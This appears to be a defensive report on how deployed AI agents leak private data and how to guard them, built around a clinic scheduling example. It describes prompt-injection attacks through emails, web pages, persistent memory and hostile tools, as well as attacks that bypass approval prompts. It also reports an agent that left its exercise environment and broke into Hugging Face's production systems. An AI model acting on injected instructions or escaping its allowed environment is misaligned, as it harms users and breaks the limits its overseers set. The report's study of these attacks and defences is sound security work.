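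Notebookcheck reports that Zenity demonstrated takeovers of five AI browsers at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Gemini in Chrome. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to take over a browser. Zenity had first shown the technique on Comet in March. Its success against products from several developers suggests that these assistants share a weakness in how they handle the content they read.

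Some attacks can outlast the session in which they begin. In part of the CoSnitch chain, a web page placed instructions in the user's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. According to TechRadar, these instructions survived changing the password and ending all sessions, the usual response to a stolen account. The data store needs to record the source of each memory so that the clinic can find and delete everything that came from a hostile page.

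### Time between report and repair

Users of a cloud assistant depend on the vendor to fix weaknesses, so their risk depends partly on how long a fix takes. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about eight to fix CoSnitch. The Next Web reports that fixing Reprompt, a one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot, took from August 2025 to January 2026. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed in about two months.

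Microsoft fixed the ReLeak code-running flaw on 17 September, the generated-file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The repairs took between four and 16 weeks, but the exact time for each is unclear because the published dates do not show which patch fixed which reported flaw.

PromptArmor reported the problem in Rovo to Atlassian on 23 May, and more than two months later Atlassian had not fixed it. Atlassian had assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, then stopped communicating. PromptArmor published its findings to warn users, but this also revealed the unfixed weakness to attackers.

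LayerX reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, called ClaudeBleed, that let another extension give Claude any instruction and bypass its requests for confirmation. In May, Anthropic restricted such extensions to a fixed list of tasks, but the fix didn't verify who was sending the requests. The Hacker News reports that this gap was still open in July, eight versions later.

### Was ReLeak an attack?

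ReLeak was a demonstration, though some readers could have taken it for a criminal operation. In the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) calls it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The researchers' own announcement, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presents it as three chains that Cato AI Labs uncovered. Antipov adds that Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when the details became public on 3 December.

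Faisal's article is also inconsistent about who said that no customers were affected. The introduction attributes the statement to Microsoft, and the main text attributes it to Cato. Much of the data would have passed through Microsoft's servers, whose records Microsoft can search but Cato can't, so Cato's statement means only that it had heard of no victims.

Varonis found no evidence that CoSnitch had been abused. Such findings offer limited reassurance, especially when an attack removes its traces. In PromptArmor's test of Rovo, a user who returned to the conversation saw the suggested ticket updates but no sign of the theft.

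### Thefts that involved agents

For confirmed harm, the best-documented cases are attacks on programmers. They rely mainly on ordinary malicious software, and the agents play different parts in them. Matsuoka collected these incidents up to August 2026:

| Incident | The agent's part | What happened | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | It was meant to carry out the attacker's instruction | An official release told the agent to delete files and cloud resources, but an error stopped the code from running | One release, which Amazon replaced |
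| Nx, August 2025 | Malware tried to use installed coding agents to find sensitive files | Credentials appeared in repositories under the victims' own accounts | No number of victims given |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | None | A self-copying program stole credentials and published them | 796 software packages, by Datadog's count |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Its startup settings ran the malware again | The program collected credentials and spread to other projects | About 323 software packages |

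The Nx case comes closest to a privacy attack through an agent. Attackers put malicious code into published packages of Nx, a set of tools for building software. On a victim's computer, the code looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and tried to run them without the usual approval, so that they would help list sensitive files. The malware used the agent as a program with broad access to the computer. The attackers had not tampered with the models, and they did not need hidden text to redirect an agent already working for someone else.

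It is unclear how much the agents added to the theft. The malicious code also scanned computers and collected credentials by itself, so a model may not have found the stolen ones. Even so, any malicious program on the same computer as the clinic's scheduling assistant may be able to give it orders, and could use it to reach the whole patient database if the assistant has that access. The assistant should run separately with narrow permissions, and other programs should not be able to switch off its approval step.

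Shai-Hulud 2.0 involved no model, but its successor, Mini Shai-Hulud, shows how agents can help ordinary malware persist. It added itself to the settings that a coding agent reads when it starts, so each new session ran the credential thief again. Deleting the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed it, so anyone cleaning up after such an incident also has to inspect the agent's settings, add-ons and startup files.

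Datadog reported that the packages affected by Shai-Hulud 2.0 had more than 20 million weekly downloads. That figure is their normal download volume, not a count of victims. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and not every copy would have been a malicious version.

In the Amazon Q incident, the attacker's instruction reached users through an official release, but a programming error prevented the damage. Although the instruction was written to destroy data, the same route could have delivered one to copy files. Amazon revoked the credential the attacker had used and issued a clean version.

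### Malicious add-ons

Attackers can also publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it. *MalTool* had shown that models could write such tools cheaply, which placed them at level A. Matsuoka cites research that confirmed hostile agent add-ons in public collections by observing the add-ons' behaviour. This evidence moves malicious tools to level C, but it does not establish how many people installed the add-ons or lost data.

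One well-known example from 2025 is postmark-mcp, an MCP tool for sending email that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Such a tool does the copying in its own code, so messages leak even when the agent writes the right message to the right person.

Network rules can't easily stop this, because an email tool must be able to send email. A check on the agent's call would show only the intended recipient. The clinic could instead examine the tool's code before loading it and again before each update, since a new version can add the copying. It could also send all mail through its own server and compare the recipients there with those the agent requested. This would reveal a hidden recipient, provided the tool had no other route to the internet.

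### Criminals and indirect prompt injection

The demonstrations against Copilot and Agentforce relied on indirect prompt injection, whereas the confirmed thefts from programmers relied mainly on malicious packages. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of preparation rather than a count of successful thefts.

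Finding new weaknesses may also be getting easier. Varonis discovered CoSnitch largely by holding a long conversation with Copilot. According to Antipov, the ReLeak researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A criminal group could presumably use agents in the same way, but the published accounts contain no estimate of how much time or skill the researchers saved.

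Agents have also entered other organisations' systems without a thief directing them. Matsuoka describes an OpenAI agent that, during an assigned hacking exercise, left its intended environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another evaluation, a model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems, making it possible to steal credentials and gain further access. Both incidents caused real security breaches, but they differ from an attack on a clinic's pipeline because the agent was the intruder and the data was in another organisation's system.

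### Faults that expose one customer to another

A company can expose private data even when there is no attacker or malicious tool. In 2025, a fault in the MCP service of Asana, which makes project management software, could have shown one customer's information to another. If the clinic's supplier made a similar mistake, another clinic's assistant might retrieve Ana's record while answering a harmless question.

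The staff at the other clinic would have done nothing wrong, and neither assistant would have followed a hidden instruction, so an injection classifier would have nothing to detect. The protection belongs in the data store's access rules. The supplier also has to separate customers' data in caches and logs, which even a correct database rule doesn't cover.

This kind of fault can expose many customers' data at once, even if other customers retrieve little or none of it. A useful incident report would count separately the customers whose data was available to others and those whose data another customer retrieved. Investigators can get the second number from access logs only if the logs record which customer's data each request returned.

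### What the number of reports can show

The demonstrations show that attacks work on real products with their normal safeguards switched on, which is stronger evidence of feasibility than a laboratory test of a simplified agent. They are little help in estimating how often data leaks, because researchers publish the weaknesses they find but rarely list the products that resisted attack. Without the total number of products tested, a count of reports can't be converted into a rate.

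Copilot appears in five of the cases above (EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak). This does not show that it is the least safe assistant, because many businesses use it, it has access to valuable data, and the same few research teams have studied it repeatedly. A less popular product may have no reported weaknesses because no one has examined it.

Severity scores estimate how bad a weakness could be under certain conditions, not how often it is exploited. The estimate can also change. Antipov reports that ReLeak's code-running flaw first scored 7.4 and later 8.6. The 100% success rate that Matsuoka cites for ShadowLeak, another demonstration on a commercial service, doesn't measure frequency either.

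The lack of known victims provides some information, depending on how visible a theft would be. Suppose that $n$ thefts have occurred and that each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public. The probability that nobody hears of any is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If $d$ is 10%, ten thefts would all stay hidden about 35% of the time, while 100 would almost certainly produce at least one report. If $d$ is only 0.1%, 100 thefts would all stay hidden about 90% of the time. These values of $d$ are invented, and real discoveries are not independent, since one discovered theft may lead a vendor to search its logs and find the rest. But the calculation shows why a lack of reports is stronger evidence against conspicuous attacks than against quiet ones.

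### Why membership inference may go unseen

None of the incidents described here involved membership inference or shadow models. This could mean that attackers do not use these methods against deployed agents, or that these attacks go unnoticed.

Few reports are likely even if such attacks happen. An attacker can train shadow models on a private computer, where the clinic can't see them, then ask questions that may look like ordinary patient enquiries. The answers come back through the normal chat window, so nothing appears in an unfamiliar server's logs, and no stolen file turns up for sale. If Ana's employer learns that her letter is in the clinic's knowledge base, she might, for example, lose a promotion without knowing why.

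Vulnerability reporting also suits document theft better than membership inference. A researcher can show a vendor a stolen document and explain how it got out, and the vendor can block that route. Membership inference produces a probability that a given record is in the data. The leak may come from how the model learned or how accurately it answers, so the vendor may have no single error to fix. An outsider also can't easily verify a result against a live service, because only the operator knows which records are in it.

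Attackers may also have little reason to use membership inference, which only confirms whether a known document is present. An attack like EchoLeak could return the text of messages they had never seen, which someone seeking money would probably prefer. Membership inference suits someone with a particular target, as Ana's employer or former partner might have in her, and they are unlikely to announce a success.

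The same uncertainty surrounds tampered models like those Zhang and Pei built. In sources reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented forensic proof of a backdoor in any released model's weights. Because such backdoors are hard to find, the lack of public proof is weaker evidence of their absence than a clean inspection would be.

An operator can test whether membership inference works on its own service without waiting for a victim. The clinic could write a set of invented patient letters, put a random half into the knowledge base and keep the other half out. It could then run the attack through the public interface and count how many of the included letters the attack identifies at a fixed false-positive rate. This would measure how exposed the assistant is, but would not show whether anyone had already used the method on Ana.

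## Tests of defences that span the whole pipeline

Vendors fixed many of the weaknesses in deployed agents by blocking the route researchers had used to get data out. Other defences try to protect the pipeline wherever data enters or leaves. Some make the model less likely to obey planted instructions, some limit what the agent may do, and others track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

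### Models that resist injected instructions

Developers can train a model on examples in which a document or tool result contains a command, and reward it for ignoring the command and finishing the user's task. This training is not fully reliable, so they also add filters. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In a setting called auto mode, a second filter blocks tool calls that look dangerous. At the clinic, the probes would act at context assembly, when the assistant opens a referral letter, and the second filter would act at the tool gateway, when the assistant tries to email a record.

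Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test used 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions, in 37 scenarios that included data theft. Without the injection filters, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% with 15 attempts.

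Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better than fixed tests like this one suggest. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan's software had improved by practising on the same scenarios, and a browser test with attacks developed against an earlier Claude model:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no injection filters | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios with a success |
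|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attack software | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attack software | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, with auto mode as the filter | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Against the newer software, the filters stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two more scenarios. They would help a clinic that receives one malicious letter much more than a clinic whose attacker can keep trying.

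The coding results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. When a request looks like hacking, a separate filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the newer attack software's successes came from the older model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.1%. But the filter did not divide the requests at random, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to resist.

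OpenAI's figures show that its models resist commands typed by a user (direct injections) more often than commands hidden in outside content (indirect injections). According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Those attacks show that the model is not immune, but PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss.

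These tests use different attacks, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the developers. The results also do not apply to newer versions such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Within the Claude family, the smaller Sonnet 5 resisted the newer attack software better than Fable 5.1 when neither had injection filters, with an attack success rate of 19.47%.

### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

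$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a stranger sends the clinic malicious letters, and the assistant obeys each with probability 2.87%, the failure rate implied by the GPT-6 Sol figure. After 24 letters, the chance that at least one has worked is about 50%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 2.4% after 24 letters and 63% after 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface. The formula predicts near-certain success well before 200 attempts, but the measured rate at 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, so in some scenarios the attacks evidently failed however often they were repeated. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, so a clinic needs results for the kind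 of work its own assistant does.

An attacker can also send the same letter to many clinics. If the attack succeeds at each of $n$ clinics with probability $p$, the expected number of successes is $np$, whether or not the attempts are independent. With 1,000 clinics, an attacker can expect one success at a rate of 0.1% and about 29 at 2.87%. A criminal who does not care whose records they steal can therefore profit from a rate that looks negligible to a single clinic.

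These calculations may overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal. As Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Gray Swan also selected its competition attacks because they worked on several models.

### Permissions for each task

The second family of defences is meant to limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Google suggests enforcing least privilege with reference monitors, software outside the model that checks every access.

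Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), gives developers a language for writing access rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call depending on its arguments, and ordinary software applies the rules before the call runs. For Ana's request about her appointment and her bill, the clinic's rules could be:

- The assistant may search only Ana's records.
- It may change only Thursday's follow-up visit.
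- It may send the billing agent only her name and invoice number.
- It may email only the address on her file.

The software blocks everything else. A planted letter could still cause the model to try to email Ana's record to a stranger, but the call would fail. The letter could also contain an instruction to move her visit to an inconvenient time, and the rules would permit that.

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent can have a language model write them from the user's request and update them during the task. The first set is safe from planted text if the model has not read any, but an update based on a tool result might be manipulated.

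Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its 97 ordinary tasks involve email and calendars, workplace chat, banking and travel. Combining these tasks with an attacker's goals gives 629 security tests, which measure whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. The first version of the Progent paper reported that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%.

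The drawback appears when a request changes halfway, as when Ana mentions her dizziness. Rules written for the original request would stop the assistant from contacting her doctor, while rules broad enough to cover every possible follow-up would protect very little.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test to apply when they design an agent. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

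- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting an appointment. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions.

The clinic's assistant has all three when it reads a referral letter, opens a patient's record and sends an email. The clinic could split the work into two sessions. One would read the letter and fill in a form, without access to records or email. The other would use the form to make the booking but never see the letter. The form would have to be limited to fixed choices, such as dates and departments, because a free-text box could carry instructions hidden in the letter into the second session. Memory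 shared between the sessions could do the same.

### User approval

Google also recommends user approval for any action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. Requiring approval would have interrupted several of the thefts that researchers demonstrated in commercial products. But the recommendation covers nearly everything useful the clinic's assistant does, so staff would have to approve every booking and email.

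People may then approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, because most requests may have deserved approval. A better test would mix harmful requests into people's normal work and count how many they approved. The figures that Zhao and colleagues cite are stronger evidence, because they show that many experienced users approve every action automatically.

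One remedy is for the agent to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported 84% fewer permission requests in internal use when the coding agent ran inside a sandbox, which set fixed limits on the files and network addresses it could reach. Because software enforced these limits, the agent did not have to ask about each action within them.

Another remedy is to have a model decide, as in auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default in Claude Code. According to its card, an attack would have to defeat both the probes and the filter on tool calls. If one of these defences missed 10% of attacks, the other missed 20%, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 2%. But an attack that looks like normal work could fool both, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

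The approval box also has to show the recipient and any private data being sent. An unfamiliar address beside the words "contains Ana Ruiz's diagnosis" might help a receptionist detect a theft, whereas "Send email?" does not.

### Links and outbound connections

Restrictions on outbound connections can work even if the model, the permissions and the user have all failed to stop an attack. Google warns that displaying an agent's output without sanitising it can cause an application to run an attacker's code as well as leak data. The clinic could show web addresses as plain text, load images only from its own server, and let each tool contact only the services it needs.

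These rules are easy to enforce because they do not depend on what the text means. They belong in the infrastructure layer and make the application slightly less convenient, since a patient would have to copy an address for a map instead of clicking it. Their weak point is the list of permitted destinations. In both EchoLeak and ReLeak, data left through Microsoft services that the application trusted. The restrictions also do not stop an email that sends the wrong patient's record to an approved cardiologist.

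### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can stop that email because it checks both the message's contents and its destination. Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Software labels every piece of data and updates the labels as a program combines the data.

A label for the clinic needs two parts. Let $R$ be the set of people who may read an item, and let $t$ be 1 if the item comes from a trusted source and 0 if it does not. If the software computes something from items 1 and 2, the result gets the label

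$$(R_1 \cap R_2,\; \min(t_1, t_2))$$

When two items are combined, only people who may read both may read the result. AgentCrypt uses the same rule for its encrypted answers. The result is trusted only if both items are. For example, a summary that combines Ana's record with a stranger's letter would be untrusted, and only Ana and the staff who treat her would be allowed to read it.

The software then checks each tool call against two rules. The first is that an action with consequences, such as sending an email, may not depend on untrusted data in ways the policy forbids. The second is that outgoing data may go only to people in $R$. The cardiologist is in $R$ for Ana's record but not for another patient's, so the software blocks the mistaken email even though the address is approved.

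The ideal guarantee is called noninterference, a term from work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. Let $x$ be the data an observer may read, $h$ the data they may not read, and $O(x, h)$ everything they see. Then

$$O(x, h) = O(x, h') \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } h'$$

If someone changed Ana's diagnosis from migraine to epilepsy, an outsider would see no difference in anything the assistant sent. A matching guarantee for trust ensures that changing the stranger's letter would not change which consequential actions the assistant takes.

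The labels spread too far when applied directly to an agent, because anything in the context can influence the next call. After the assistant opens one outside letter, the software has to treat all the assistant's later calls as untrusted, so it would block both the booking and the theft. Two systems from 2025 avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL and the referral letter

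*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without ever receiving untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to read Ana's new referral letter, book the appointment it recommends and email her the time. The letter contains hidden instructions to send her record to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

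1. The privileged model reads only the receptionist's request. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the department and urgency, finds a slot, books it and emails Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the letter and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter and fills in the two fields. It may be fooled by the hidden instructions, but it can only return values for those fields.
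4. The interpreter records that the chosen slot depends on the letter, so the slot inherits the letter's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the clinic's policy. Ana's address comes from her patient file and she may read the appointment details, so the email goes out.

The stranger's instructions never become a step in the program. If the receptionist had asked the assistant to reply to the address in the letter, the recipient would depend on untrusted text, so the interpreter would block any private data from being sent there or ask the receptionist to approve sending it.

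The letter can still do harm by giving false information, because CaMeL controls what happens to data but cannot check whether the data is true. The letter could name the wrong department or describe a routine problem as urgent, and the program would book accordingly.

Information can also escape through the program's behaviour. If a program contacts an outside website once for each of Ana's prescriptions, the website's owner can count them without receiving any prescription data. An error that occurs only for certain records can leak information in a similar way. CaMeL's stricter mode tracks more of the ways data affects the program's behaviour, but it also blocks more legitimate work.

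CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with a provable guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each request slower and more expensive. The guarantee comes from the interpreter and its policies, so it holds whatever wording an attacker uses, provided the labels and policies are correct and the interpreter has no bugs.

CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what a document contains. If a receptionist asks the assistant to "do whatever the referral letter asks", the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the letter, and letting it do so would remove the protection.

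### FIDES and decisions along the way

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the model plan one step at a time. This suits tasks in which the next step depends on the last result, such as trying another doctor when the first has no free slots. With the same referral letter, it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads the receptionist's request, which is trusted, and calls the tool that fetches the letter.
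2. FIDES stores the letter in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model's context remains trusted.
3. To choose a department, the planning model has a separate, isolated model read the letter and pick from a fixed list.
4. The planning model finds a slot and calls the booking and email tools. FIDES checks the labels of its context and of each argument before a call runs.
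5. If the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable. Its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any later call that requires a trusted one.

The third step limits how much the letter can influence the plan. A choice among 12 departments carries at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of information, too little for an email address or a new instruction. A policy can therefore safely allow more actions to depend on that choice than on free text. The letter could still lead to a booking with the wrong department, as it could with CaMeL.

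Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo and found that hiding text in variables let the agent complete a wider range of tasks under a security guarantee than basic label tracking did. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how often the planner has to read the hidden text before it acts. Booking an appointment seldom requires this, but drafting and sending a thoughtful reply to a doctor's letter usually would.

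Both systems were designed around one agent, but instructions can also travel between agents. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a successor to CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which protects groups of agents that pass tasks to one another. No attack succeeded on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On another benchmark, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent. At the clinic, this kind of protection would prevent an instruction in the letter from reaching the billing agent as if the scheduling assistant had written it.

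### Leaks that pass through permitted answers

AgentDojo tests whether planted text can redirect an agent. A perfect score says nothing about attacks that need no planted text, and those are where the three families differ most from one another:

| Attack | Resistant model and filters | Limited permissions | Information-flow control | Further defence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text tells the agent to send out a record | Lower the success rate | Stop it if the recipient or exit is not approved | Stops it if the labels are right | Limits on outbound connections |
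| A hostile tool asks for the conversation as an argument | Little help if the request looks normal | Can reject the argument or the tool | Stops it if the supplier may not read the conversation | Isolation of the tool's code |
| One agent sends another too much | No help against honest mistakes | Can limit the fields in each message | Needs labels for each purpose | Rules for each recipient, at the messaging layer |
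| An authorised user slowly copies a collection | Little help | Can cap the number of records | Allows each answer | Rate or coverage limits at the data store |
| Membership inference on a shared knowledge base or memory | Little help | Access rules help if the user may not read the record | Allows answers from shared records | Separation or added noise at the data store |
| Membership inference on a trained model | Little help | Little help | Labels do not normally survive training | Differential privacy in training |
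| Inference from combined sources | Little help | Can reduce the number of sources | Fails if the recipient may read every source | Review at the orchestration layer |

Slow copying gets past information-flow control for the same reason it gets past access control. Labels restrict who may receive an item, but not how many items one person may collect.

Blocking an answer because of its label can enable membership inference on a knowledge base. Suppose Ana's former partner asks the clinic's assistant a question that retrieves her letter. The answer inherits the letter's label, which excludes him, so the software refuses to send it. He would get an ordinary answer if her letter were not in the store, so the refusal reveals that it is there. The clinic avoids this by applying its access rules before the search.

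Limiting the information in each answer does not help against membership inference. FIDES can restrict an answer to yes or no, which carries one bit, but whether a document is in the database is itself a yes-or-no question. The Interrogation Attack used 30 such answers to infer whether one document was there.

The labelling rule is too restrictive for trained models. If the clinic trains a model on letters from 5,000 patients, the weights depend on all the letters, so only someone allowed to read all 5,000 could use the model. That would exclude every patient. In practice, developers drop the labels when training begins, and flow control no longer protects the letters. Differential privacy justifies dropping the labels because it limits how much any one letter can affect the model.

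Flow control stops an inference from combined sources only if the recipient isn't allowed to read at least one of them. In the example of the expense report that revealed a job interview, the manager presumably wasn't allowed to see the employee's search history. A report that drew on that history would inherit its label, and the software would not send it to the manager. But if the manager was allowed to read the receipt, the calendar and the contact card, the software would let through any conclusion the assistant drew from those three.

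All these results assume correct labels, and labelling a conversation correctly is as hard here as it is in AgentCrypt. If the software labels Ana's whole conversation at the strictest level because she mentioned her counselling group, the front desk cannot see that she wants a different day.

### Whether the agent is still useful

The main objection to strict controls is that they remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful. Kim and colleagues describe seven ways in which an agent can be flexible: the outside data it accepts, the sensitive data it can reach, its workflow, its actions, its memory, its tools and its user interface. More flexibility generally makes an agent more capable but also gives attackers more opportunities. An assistant limited to a fixed plan, approved tools and known data starts to resemble the clinic's previous booking software.

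With CaMeL, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by seven percentage points, a loss that supporters of flow control can call modest. But this average does not show which tasks were lost. If the clinic bought the assistant mainly to act on incoming letters, they could include much of the work it cares about. The clinic would have to test the controls on a sample of its own requests to find out.

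A stronger reply is that the clinic can restrict each kind of flexibility separately. Ana's request to move an appointment needs a flexible workflow because nobody knows in advance which slots are free, but it doesn't need unknown tools, other patients' records or a memory that lasts beyond the session. Most scheduling requests are probably similar, so the clinic could reserve wider access for the few that need it.

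Flow control can also make approval more practical. In a hypothetical week, the assistant handles 1,000 requests and changes data or sends a message twice in each. Requiring approval every time would produce 2,000 prompts. Requiring it only when a flow breaks a rule would produce about 70, if that happened in 7% of requests. A receptionist is more likely to read 70 warnings that name the data and the recipient than 2,000 routine prompts.

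Some developers may prefer to wait for models that resist injection well enough to need fewer restrictions. In the browser test, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 worked with auto mode on. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove reliability in other settings. A rate of 0.3% may be acceptable for an assistant that recommends restaurants. The clinic can't make a diagnosis private again once a stranger has read it, so it has more reason to accept a less flexible assistant and have a receptionist read the letters the software can't safely act on.
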